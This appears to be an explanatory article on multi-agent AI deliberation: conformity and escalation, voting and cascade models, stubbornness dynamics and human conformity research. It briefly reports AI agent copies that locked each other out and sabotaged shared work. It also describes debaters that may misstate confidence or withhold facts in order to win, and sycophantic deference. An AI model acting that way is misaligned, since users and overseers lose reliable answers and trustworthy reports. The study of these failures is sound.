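# Calibrating how much AI agents should disagree with each other

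## Deliberation between AI agents and the two ways it fails

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, often using tools such as a web browser or code editor, and often receiving messages from other agents. Developers run agents in groups because one agent may catch another's mistake, and because several attempts at a hard problem cover more possible solutions than a single attempt. In multi-agent deliberation, the agents answer a question, see each other's answers or reasoning, and may revise their own. Some procedure then produces a final answer from the group.

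Groups of AI agents can fail by agreeing too readily, so that one agent's error becomes everyone's. They can also fail by opposing each other so hard that none of them learns anything. A designer who tries to prevent one failure has some reason to worry about causing the other.

### How a deliberation runs

Many experiments follow a protocol that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, wrote out formally. In the starting round each agent sees only the question and writes an answer with its reasons. In every later round each agent sees the question again, together with its own previous response and everyone else's, and writes a new response. When the rounds run out, the answer that most agents give becomes the group's answer. If $g_i^t$ stands for what agent $i$ writes in round $t$, the later rounds have the form

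$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\, o_i^t,\, g_i^{t-1})\big),$$

where $l_i$ is the agent's language model, $P$ the instruction it receives, $q$ the question, $o_i^t$ the other agents' responses from the round before, and $g_i^{t-1}$ the agent's own. (The sign ∼ marks a random draw, since a language model can answer the same input differently on different tries.) Nothing in the formula fixes how heavily the agent should weigh $o_i^t$ against $g_i^{t-1}$. That comes out of the model's training and the wording of $P$. The weight an agent keeps on its own first view after it has seen the views of others is its stubbornness, which is a neutral term: a stubborn agent may well be right.

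The aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several answers into one, can let one agent decide instead of taking a vote. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 Claude agents searched open-source software for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided which reported flaws were valid and new.

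The method dates from May 2023, when two research groups published versions of it. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) mostly used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and two rounds of discussion. On a hundred arithmetic problems, the copies that discussed their answers got 81.8% right, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. However, later comparisons have often found discussion no better than a vote.

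In one of their worked examples, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The second agent correctly answers 595. The first agent guesses the number of rubies and answers 225. After reading the other solution, it adopts the correct number of rubies, 140, but keeps a mistaken subtraction in its emerald count and answers 560. A round later it writes that it agrees with the second agent and answers 595. The first agent visibly works through an argument in the middle step, but in the last step it only states its agreement without explaining where its emerald count went wrong, and an agent giving in to a mistaken colleague could have written the same sentence.

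Some groups settled on wrong answers, which the agents then affirmed with confidence. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable". They also found that when the instruction presented the other agents' opinions as "additional advice", the agents held on to their own solutions longer, and the slower debates ended in better answers.

The other group, Liang and colleagues (2023), started from nearly the opposite worry. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, they noted that a model reviewing its own work tends to stick with its first answer even when that answer is wrong. So they set up a debate between two models, told one of them to disagree, and added a judge. After each round the judge either declares the question solved or lets the debate continue, and if the rounds run out, it extracts an answer from the transcript. One test sentence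 was a Chinese phrase that literally means eating up an enemy division. GPT-3.5 translated it literally, and did so again after reflecting on its answer. In the debate, the opposing side proposed "eliminate", and the judge accepted it in the second round.

Liang and colleagues also tried instructions with four levels of opposition, from reaching full consensus on every point to disagreeing on every point. Some opposition was necessary for good translations, but the highest level did not produce the best ones. They guessed that the debaters had begun trying to win.

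### Debate as a tool of oversight

The word "debate" has an older use in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems whose answers they cannot check unaided. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

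In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but the agents have narrowed the dispute to one point that the judge can settle. If Alice instead answers Bob's first move with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that this rule is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they accept it because they have in mind agents at the end of training, which already use the best arguments available.

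In oversight debate, then, changing one's mind counts as defeat, and the rules settle in advance how much the agents will oppose each other. In deliberation an agent that changes its mind for a good reason has done exactly what the method is for. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates the two purposes in the same way, as debate for oversight and debate for answer generation. The problem of when to yield belongs to the second. (The 2023 design with two debaters and a judge borrows the form of the first, but its aim is a better answer.)

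### One question, two runs

In a hypothetical case that illustrates both failures, five agents get this question: A firm's server copies its whole database on Sunday night, and on each following night only what has changed since the night before. On Thursday the disk fails, and the firm finds that Tuesday's copy is unreadable. What is the latest night's version of the database that the firm can restore in full?

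The answer is Monday. Tuesday's changes were saved only in Tuesday's copy, so Wednesday's copy, though intact, is incomplete without it. Agents 1 and 2 see this. Agents 3, 4 and 5 answer Wednesday because it is the newest copy that opens.

In the first run, Agent 2 reads the other responses and sees that three agents disagree with it. None of them has mentioned Tuesday's changes, but Agent 2 writes that, in view of the others' analysis, Wednesday seems right. In the next round, Agent 1 faces four opponents instead of three, now including Agent 2, and it switches too. The agents vote unanimously for a database that is missing a day's changes. Neither agent changed its answer because of an argument. Conformity is adopting an answer because others hold it, not because of the reasons they give. A conformity cascade is a chain in which each agent that conforms makes the next more likely to conform.

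Real groups show at least the outward signs of this. Wynn and colleagues found that agents moved from correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse, although their models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) were small and already old in 2025. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five ways of organising agents on the same forecasting questions. On one question, three of the five arrangements put the chance of a certain movement in the oil price at between 55% and 85%. The two in which agents talked over several rounds put it at 12% and 15%, and the movement happened. The study discusses this question because the arrangements differed so widely on it, so this one case doesn't show how common such collapses are.

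The second run begins from the same five answers. Agent 1 explains that Tuesday's changes are gone. Agent 3 replies that Wednesday's file opens without error, and raises its stated confidence from 80% to 90%. Agent 1 writes that only a careless reader could miss the gap, and is now 95% sure. Agent 3 calls this obstruction and says it is certain. Neither has offered a new reason since its first reply. The other three switch between the two positions, and after the last round two agents support each position while the fifth declines to choose. A rule that requires agreement returns no answer, and the result of a majority vote would depend on which round was last.

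This is adversarial escalation, in which agents grow more certain, hostile or forceful in response to each other. Agent 1 is right throughout, but this does not help because Agent 3 can respond to its insults instead of the point about Tuesday.

A group can also fail to agree without any escalation. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked agents to agree on a number when they had no reason to prefer one number to another. Agreement was unreliable even when every agent was honest, and became less reliable in larger groups, mostly because the agents stalled or ran out of time. The simulated jurors in *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) stayed anchored to their first votes while maintaining what the paper calls "flat civility". A stalemate is therefore weak evidence of escalation. To identify escalation, one has to check whether each side hardened its position in response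 to the other.

Researchers use the term disagreement collapse for a group that starts with at least one correct member but doesn't end in agreement on the correct answer. Both runs fit this definition, so a high rate of disagreement collapse could come from agents that give in, agents that never change their answers, or a mixture of the two. The remedy would presumably depend on which.

Neither failure looks common from the labels alone. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 456 records of agents failing to communicate or deliberate effectively. Only 5 show dogmatic refusal to revise, and only 1 shows sycophancy, which covers deferring to another agent or to a majority without evaluating the claim. In 156, though, agents let weak or conflicting reasoning pass without much scrutiny, or made poor use of strong evidence. Some of these may be cases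 of conformity that received a different label. In the first run above, for example, the missing objection is conspicuous, but a reader of the transcript would find little open deference.

### Four things that "disagreement" can mean

In everyday speech, disagreement between agents can mean four things. An agent can hold a different answer from its colleagues, say that it differs (which is dissent if most of the group holds the other view), refuse to revise its answer after hearing the others out, or act against another agent, for instance by blocking or undoing its work. An instruction that changes one of these may not change the others.

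Qian has the clearest evidence for this, from groups of two or three agents discussing 50 opinion questions. The agents ran on fairly recent models (versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). At each turn, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test the other's position, or no instruction about tone. It then replied and reported how far it agreed with its colleague and which answer it now held. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly turns and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones, depending on the group. But in every type of group, agents still held their original answer at their last turn in more than 90% of cases.

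Part of this result is unsurprising, because the agents strongly agreed with most of what they read even without a tone instruction, so there was often little to revise. In one exchange, two agents both rejected the statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl, and the hostile instruction only made one criticize the other's reasons for the same answer. But Qian also ran a version in which one agent was privately instructed to oppose its colleague's central conclusion. This produced much more expressed disagreement, but the colleague changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions.

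A firm answer also doesn't prove that an agent ignores arguments. When a colleague pushed back and the agent then reported strong agreement with the objection, it switched its option in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group. Each group had at most 20 such turns, which is a small sample. All of the questions were also matters of opinion, where keeping an answer isn't a mistake, so the rates are weak evidence of how the same models would behave on the database problem.

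Refusal to revise can be just as hard to spot from tone, as the polite jurors show. *12 Angry AI Agents* recommends that anyone who uses a panel of models as judges compare the final votes with the first ones. If the first votes predict the last, it argues, the panel only appears to deliberate.

Agents can act against each other even without disagreeing about the facts. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting orders to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language. The copies locked each other out of the system and sabotaged each other's work. Each quickly assumed the others were hostile, which may have been the only thing it was wrong about.

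### One scale or two

The two failed runs seem to sit at opposite ends of a single scale, from agents that always yield to agents that never do, and the best setting would lie somewhere between. The early experiments fit this picture. A few words of instruction made agents hold out longer and do better, while an order to disagree about everything went too far. An agent in the middle of a discussion also cannot look up whether it is Agent 1, who should hold firm, or Agent 3, who should not, and telling both to stand their ground helps Agent 1 but entrenches Agent 3.

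However, a best result at a middle setting does not establish that there is only one scale. Two unrelated faults could respond to the same instruction, and tuning it would still find a compromise between them. Du and colleagues suspected that their agents may have been agreeable because of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and Wynn and colleagues suspected the same. *12 Angry AI Agents* attributes the opposite behavior, jurors refusing to change their position, to that kind of training, and notes that Llama-4-Scout, which had less of it, changed its position more readily. None of these papers tested the effect of the training in a controlled experiment. If both suspicions are right, the same training makes a model too yielding in one setting and too rigid in another, and no single number can describe it. Anthropic likewise argues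 against a single setting for trust.

Ideally, agents would show calibrated disagreement, meaning that their readiness to differ or yield matches the evidence about who is right. In the database case, Agent 2 would keep its answer until someone accounts for Tuesday's changes, and Agent 3 would give up its answer once it sees that it cannot account for them. Whether a single setting can produce both behaviors is an open question, but the two views predict different results. If the failures are opposite ends of one scale, whatever stops Agent 2 from giving in should also make Agent 3 harder to persuade. If they need separate remedies, it should be possible to fix the first run without making the second worse.

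## What mathematical models say about votes, cascades and stubbornness

Suppose the five agents in the database case never saw each other's answers, and the firm simply counted their votes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often such a majority is right. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each has the same probability $p$, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that they err independently, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no hint about the others. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd number of voters is right more often than any single member. The majority's accuracy improves as the group grows, and in a very large group it is almost certainly right.

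If each of five voters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 84% of the time. Eleven such voters reach 92%, and twenty-one reach 97%. The database case began with two agents right and three wrong, which would happen on about 13% of questions with five such voters. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, five voters produce a correct majority 32% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure.

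Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are hard to have together, and they doubt the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. In an invented example of the problem, each voter is right 85% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap. Each voter is right 70% of the time overall, and voters err independently on any given question. But a majority of five is right on only 76% of the questions, compared with 84% if each voter were 70% accurate on every question. A thousand voters do slightly worse, at 75%, because their majority gets every ordinary question right and every trap wrong.

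The database question looks like a trap of this kind. "Take the newest copy that opens" is a natural rule of thumb, and agents with similar training could easily share it.

### What a correlated vote is worth

Agents have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. The correlation $r$ is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that are always right or wrong together. Two agents that are each right 70% of the time are both wrong on 9% of questions if they are independent, and on 19.5% if $r = 0.5$.

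One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters would give an equally steady result. The share of correct votes in a group varies from question to question, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance for $n$ agents as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

For independent voters the bracket equals 1. So $n$ correlated voters give as steady an average as

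$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Ten voters with a correlation of 0.5 have the weight of $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. A hundred of them have the weight of 1.98, and no number of them can get past $1/r$, which here is 2. The general idea is much older than language models: Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

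In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates, facing items of the same difficulty, would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

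The same experiment also suggests that this problem is hard to fix. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and pairs of models from different developers were almost as correlated as pairs from the same one. The effective number for people was roughly twice as high, but the comparison somewhat favors them because the answer key was the majority view of the same pool of people.

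These models are no longer the strongest, but newer work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made trading calls with an error correlation of 0.96, which made the three of them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, no better than a single model at about 60%. Three independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

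The effective number describes how steady the average is, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. If every split vote has two right and one wrong, the majority is right 80.5% of the time, which is better than three independent voters would do (78.4%). If every split instead has one right and two wrong, the majority is right only 59.5% of the time, which is worse than a single voter, even though the correlations are the same. Finding out whether voting helps therefore requires counting how often the majority was right, as Kohli did.

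Discussion usually makes answers more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran teams of up to thirty copies of a model, mostly the small and now old Qwen2.5-7B. On hard arithmetic problems, agreement between agents (where 1 is complete agreement) rose from 0.51 before discussion to 0.78 after. Thirty agents that discussed the problems ended up with the equivalent of 1.8 distinct answers, compared with about six for thirty agents that only reconsidered their own answers.

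Having fewer different answers would be an improvement if the agents had all found the right one. Individual agents did move from wrong to right more often than the reverse. But the teams did no better than teams whose members had only reviewed their own work, so most of the benefit seems to have come from rechecking answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also offer a simple model of how agents converge. Each time an agent outside the majority sees a colleague who holds the most common answer, it adopts that answer with a fixed probability $\alpha$. When most agents already agree, the share of the disagreement that survives $\tau$ rounds with $k$ visible colleagues is roughly $(1-\alpha)^{k\tau}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and each agent sees four colleagues, 41% of the disagreement is left after one round and 17% after two. Showing each agent fewer colleagues only delays the convergence, since four rounds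 with one colleague have the same effect as one round with four. The model uses a single rate for both wrong agents who learn from the majority and right agents who give in to it, but the value of a discussion depends on the balance between the two.

### Why a rational agent ignores its own evidence

Two papers from 1992 showed that perfectly rational agents with no wish to conform can still give in to the majority, so giving in is not necessarily a sign of a flaw such as timidity or a habit of pleasing. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) considers people who decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

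Suppose agents must choose between answers A and B, which are equally likely to be correct at the start. Each agent gets a private signal, evidence that points to the correct answer 70% of the time. The first agent has only its signal, so it follows it, and the second agent can infer that signal from the first answer. If the second agent's own signal agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.

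Now suppose that the first two agents both answered A, and the third agent's signal points to B. If A is correct, the first agent had a 0.7 chance of answering A. The second agent then had a 0.85 chance of answering A too (0.7 for a signal pointing to A, plus half of the remaining 0.3 for the coin), and the third had a 0.3 chance of a signal pointing to B. If B is correct, the corresponding chances are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is correct is

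$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.65 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.1785}{0.315} \approx 0.57.$$

The third agent's signal exactly cancels the first agent's. That leaves the second agent's answer, which is weak evidence for A because it may have come from a coin toss. So the third agent answers A. It would have answered A with the opposite signal too, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer. The fourth agent and everyone after it are therefore in the same position as the third. This is called an informational cascade. It doesn't depend on the 70% figure, because the third agent's odds in favor of A are $(1+p)/(2-p)$, which is above 1 for any signal accuracy $p$ above one half.

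After two agents have answered, the probability that a cascade has begun on the correct answer is $p(1+p)/2$, or 59.5%, and the probability that one has begun on the wrong answer is $(1-p)(2-p)/2$, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the first two agents disagreed, and the third is in the same position as the first. About a quarter of the cascades that eventually form are therefore wrong ($0.195/0.79$), and adding more agents doesn't change this. A thousand agents answering in sequence will settle on the right answer about 75% of the time, which is less often than a majority vote of three agents who don't see each other's answers (78%).

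*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the same loss with two restaurants. People know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each of 100 people also gets a private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favor B, but the one person whose signal favors A happens to choose first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the second person goes by the 51% and chooses A. The second person loses nothing by this choice, but it hides their signal from everyone behind them, and they all choose A too. If the second person had stubbornly followed their own signal, the third would have known that the signals so far were one for each restaurant, and would have chosen B, as would everyone after them.

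Banerjee points out that people might all agree beforehand to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the example with 70% signals, if the first five agents answer without seeing each other, every later agent can do at least as well as their majority, which is right 84% of the time. The first five give up little accuracy, since each is right 70% of the time and seeing earlier answers would have raised the best placed of them only to about 75%. A deliberation with a private first round, like the protocol of Wynn and colleagues, already has this safeguard, but it only helps if the first answers still influence the later rounds.

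Cascades also depend on agents seeing little of each other's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everyone sees the earlier signals. Agents can still be wrong for a while in that version, but each new signal adds to the shared evidence, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes the group's answer. Even when agents see only each other's answers, a cascade is fragile because it rests on so little evidence. In the 70% example, an agent with two independent signals for B would answer B no matter how many predecessors had all answered A.

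It would also help if agents stated a probability instead of just an answer. The third agent above is 57% sure of A if its own signal points to B and 88% sure if its signal points to A, so anyone who hears the number can tell which signal it had. Economists raised a similar objection to using the early models to explain investment, because investors choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, reply that herds return if investors can choose when to act. Stated probabilities are also useful only if agents report them honestly and accurately.

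This makes it harder to judge whether Agent 2 was wrong to give up the correct answer in the first run of the database case. If all five agents had independent evidence of the same quality, three votes for Wednesday and two for Monday would make Wednesday 70% likely, and Agent 2 would have been right to switch. But if Agents 3, 4 and 5 share one rule of thumb and always answer alike, their three votes should count as one, and Monday is 70% likely. How far an agent should defer to a majority therefore depends on how correlated the majority's errors are, which the agent can't learn by counting votes. It can see whether anyone has dealt with Tuesday's missing changes, but the cascade model leaves this out.

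### Stubbornness as a number

In a deliberation the agents revise their views more than once, and they can move part of the way. The simplest model of this goes back to the psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, set out the rule. Each agent holds an opinion $x_i$, for instance its probability that an answer is correct, and in every round it replaces this with a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

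$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent gives some weight to its own opinion, and at least one agent's opinion can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, the group always ends in agreement. The opinion they settle on depends on who listens to whom. In an example from the tutorial, three agents stand in a line, and each averages its own opinion with those of its neighbors. The middle agent's initial opinion gets a weight of 3/7 in the final consensus and the others get 2/7 each, regardless of how much the middle agent knows.

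Real groups often go on disagreeing, and the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a term to account for it. In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), each agent has a stubbornness $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, and

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \theta_i\,x_i(0).$$

An agent with $\theta_i = 0$ follows the DeGroot rule, and one with $\theta_i = 1$ never changes its opinion. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, experiments with small and medium-sized groups of people have supported the model.

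If two agents start at 0.9 and 0.3 and each gives the other's opinion the same weight as its own, then without stubbornness both move to the average, 0.6, and stay there. If both have a stubbornness of 0.5, the first moves to $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.75$ and the second to $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. Their average is still 0.6, so later rounds produce the same numbers.

Equal stubbornness left the average where it was. Unequal stubbornness moves it. When all agents average over the whole group equally, their opinions end up with a mean of

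$$\frac{\sum_i \theta_i\,x_i(0)}{\sum_i \theta_i},$$

so each agent's influence is proportional to its stubbornness. That is fine if the stubborn agents are the ones with good evidence. The database case shows what happens otherwise. Let Agents 1 and 2 start out 90% sure of Monday, let the other three give Monday a 20% chance, and let everyone listen to everyone equally.

| Stubbornness of Agents 1 and 2 | Stubbornness of Agents 3, 4 and 5 | Final belief in Monday, Agents 1 and 2 | Final belief in Monday, Agents 3, 4 and 5 | Result |
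|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | All choose Wednesday |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.34 | Split, two against three |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.25 | All choose Wednesday |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.57 | All choose Monday |

In this model, the five agents never agree on Monday if they are all equally stubborn. Low stubbornness leads to the first failure, and high stubbornness leads to a stalemate. The group can agree on Monday only if the agents who are right are more stubborn than the others. This somewhat supports the view that one setting for every agent cannot produce calibrated disagreement. However, the agents in this model only average numbers, and an agent that understood the point about Tuesday would do something else.

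Researchers disagree about how well the Friedkin-Johnsen rule describes language models. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) argues that it fits, and that a deliberating group therefore computes a weighted mixture of its members' initial beliefs. The weights can change with the question, so a group could in principle give the most weight to whichever member knows most about it. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found biases unrelated to the agents' initial opinions and added a term to the rule to capture them.

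*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that repeated averaging can never take an opinion outside the range the group started with, while language models do leave that range. Sometimes they should. If two agents have independent evidence that each makes an answer 70% likely, the evidence together makes it 84% likely, but averaging would leave them both at 70%. Adversarial escalation also takes agents outside the range, so averaging rules can describe two sides that refuse to move but not two sides that drive each other apart. In the second run of the database case, Agent 3 went from 80% sure of Wednesday to 90% and then to certainty in reply to an opponent, when both averaging rules would have made it less sure.

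Researchers can give agents a chosen level of stubbornness. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) attached a numerical belief to each agent and updated it by a rule of the Friedkin-Johnsen type. The researchers could then estimate the stubbornness they had set from the conversation alone, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But every model distorted beliefs when they were communicated in language. For example, the GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Llama-4-Scout shifted them all downward. This affected more stubborn agents less, because they kept returning to their initial beliefs. So stubbornness is useful for limiting the damage from misunderstanding, regardless of which agent is right.

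### Keeping a second option alive

Agreement can also do harm when agents gather evidence as they go, because the group may stop looking. A method that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding in four or fewer of ten trials. If a whole research community sees such a result and goes back to an older method that works half the time, nobody runs the trials that would correct the mistake.

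Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who each try whichever method currently looks better and share their results with their neighbors in a network. It found that in some settings the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, because a bad run of trials discouraged only the few who had heard of it. However, the more reliable communities took longer to reach the right conclusion.

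In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubborn members can serve the same purpose. Scientists who begin with extreme beliefs keep testing a method after others would have dropped it. But when a community combined sparse communication with extreme beliefs, disagreement lasted too long and the community did worse than with either alone. Zollman calls the goal *transient diversity*, which lasts long enough for the group to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. A fixed level of stubbornness suits this goal poorly because the right amount changes over time.

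*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the parameters of Zollman's model and found that sparse communication helped mainly when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small samples and methods of nearly equal quality. On easier problems, sharing everything did no harm and was quicker. A real group seldom knows in advance which situation it is in, so a designer cannot use the model to decide how many messages to cut. The more general claim that a group should explore for a while before settling holds up better across different versions of the model. Exploration also matters more for agents that run experiments or search through code than for the five agents in the database case, which already have every fact they need.

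Another well-known argument for diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They model people who take turns improving a solution. Each person tries their own few kinds of change until none of them helps, and then someone else takes over. In this model, a randomly chosen team beats a team of the best individual performers. The best performers in a large pool resemble each other, so they get stuck at the same points, while a random team is more likely to include someone who can improve the solution further.

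In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson disputed the claim that Hong and Page had proved that diversity trumps ability, calling the arguments "fundamentally flawed". Hong and Page's theorem assumes that someone in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best one. It also lets the pool grow until the team of top performers consists of copies of the single best solver. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these premises, and it is little help in a real choice between a varied team and an able one. Reijula and Kuorikoski later reproduced the models for *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded more moderately that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

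The premise about copies is unrealistic for people but close to the truth for many groups of AI agents, since a developer can run the best available model ten times over. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing three different models was the only change they tried that got around the limit on effective team size. This is compatible with Kohli's finding that models from different developers make similar mistakes, because the two studies made different comparisons. Mixed teams can be more varied than teams of copies and still be far from independent. The Hong-Page model also assumes that everyone recognizes an improvement when they see one. Agents that write code can often check by running a test, but Agents 3, 4 and 5 had no such test and passed over the better answer when they read it.

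### Quantities that need measuring

Each of these models starts from quantities that its author chose. The jury theorem takes the accuracy of the voters and the independence of their errors as given. For a group of agents, both have to be measured on questions with known answers that resemble the ones the group will face. Measuring agreement alone is not enough, because ten agents that agree on everything may be good agents answering easy questions, or they may all be making the same mistake.

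In the cascade model, every agent knows how good the others' signals are and uses that knowledge perfectly. A language model may give a majority's view more or less weight than the evidence behind it deserves, and researchers have begun to fit curves to how strongly models follow majorities of different sizes. Philosophers dispute how far an agent should move toward an equally well-informed opponent, even when the two agree on how reliable each of them is.

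The models also include assumptions about what agents want. In the cascade model, every agent wants to be right. But Liang and colleagues suspected that their most combative debaters wanted to win, and an agent that wants to win might misstate its confidence or hold back a fact that hurts its case.

Some of these differences do not show up in a short experiment, because a single exchange is not enough to distinguish agents that converge slowly from agents that never agree. In the example of the two agents, a stubbornness of 0.5 took them from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.45 in one round. Two agents with no stubbornness who give three quarters of the weight to their own current opinion make the same move. In the second round, however, they reach 0.675 and 0.525, and they eventually meet at 0.6, while the stubborn pair stay at 0.75 and 0.45.

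## What dissent does in human groups

Models of cascades and averaging require an assumption about how much weight people give to each other's opinions. Psychologists have been measuring that weight since the 1950s, at first with a question that almost everyone answers correctly when alone.

### Giving in to a majority that is plainly wrong

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) describes experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which groups of seven to nine college students looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. All but one student in each group were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the students working for Asch all gave the same wrong answer, and the real participant, who sat near the end of the row, answered after hearing most of them.

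People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants who faced the majority went along with its wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, and a few gave in almost every time.

A single opponent had hardly any effect. Participants made errors 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% of the time against three, but adding more made little further difference. An ally who gave the correct answer cut errors to about a quarter of their usual rate. Errors also fell, to only 9%, when one of the others disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. So a good part of the majority's influence came from its unanimity.

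In the database case, Agent 1 switched to Wednesday after Agent 2 did. Asch tested much the same sequence by having a participant's ally join the majority partway through. Participants then gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally.

*The power of social influence*, a 2023 replication with 210 participants, found an error rate of 33%, and 25% when participants earned money for correct answers. Results from other replications have varied more. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, a textbook chapter, reports that conformity declined somewhat in North America after the 1950s and differs between cultures, but is considerable everywhere.

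Asch also interviewed his participants. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Their behavior is hard to reconcile with the cascade model, in which a rational agent discounts people who are only copying.

### Wanting to be accepted and wanting to be right

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes normative influence, where people conform to meet others' expectations, from informational influence, where they treat what others say as evidence about the world. The cascade model includes only informational influence.

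To tell them apart, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with some participants in booths, where they answered anonymously by pressing a button. Over 24 misleading rounds, participants who sat face to face gave in about 7 times on average, and anonymous ones about 6 times. Other anonymous participants were told they were a team and that the teams with the fewest errors would win theater tickets. They gave in about 12 times, so belonging to a team seems to have mattered more than the prize for accuracy.

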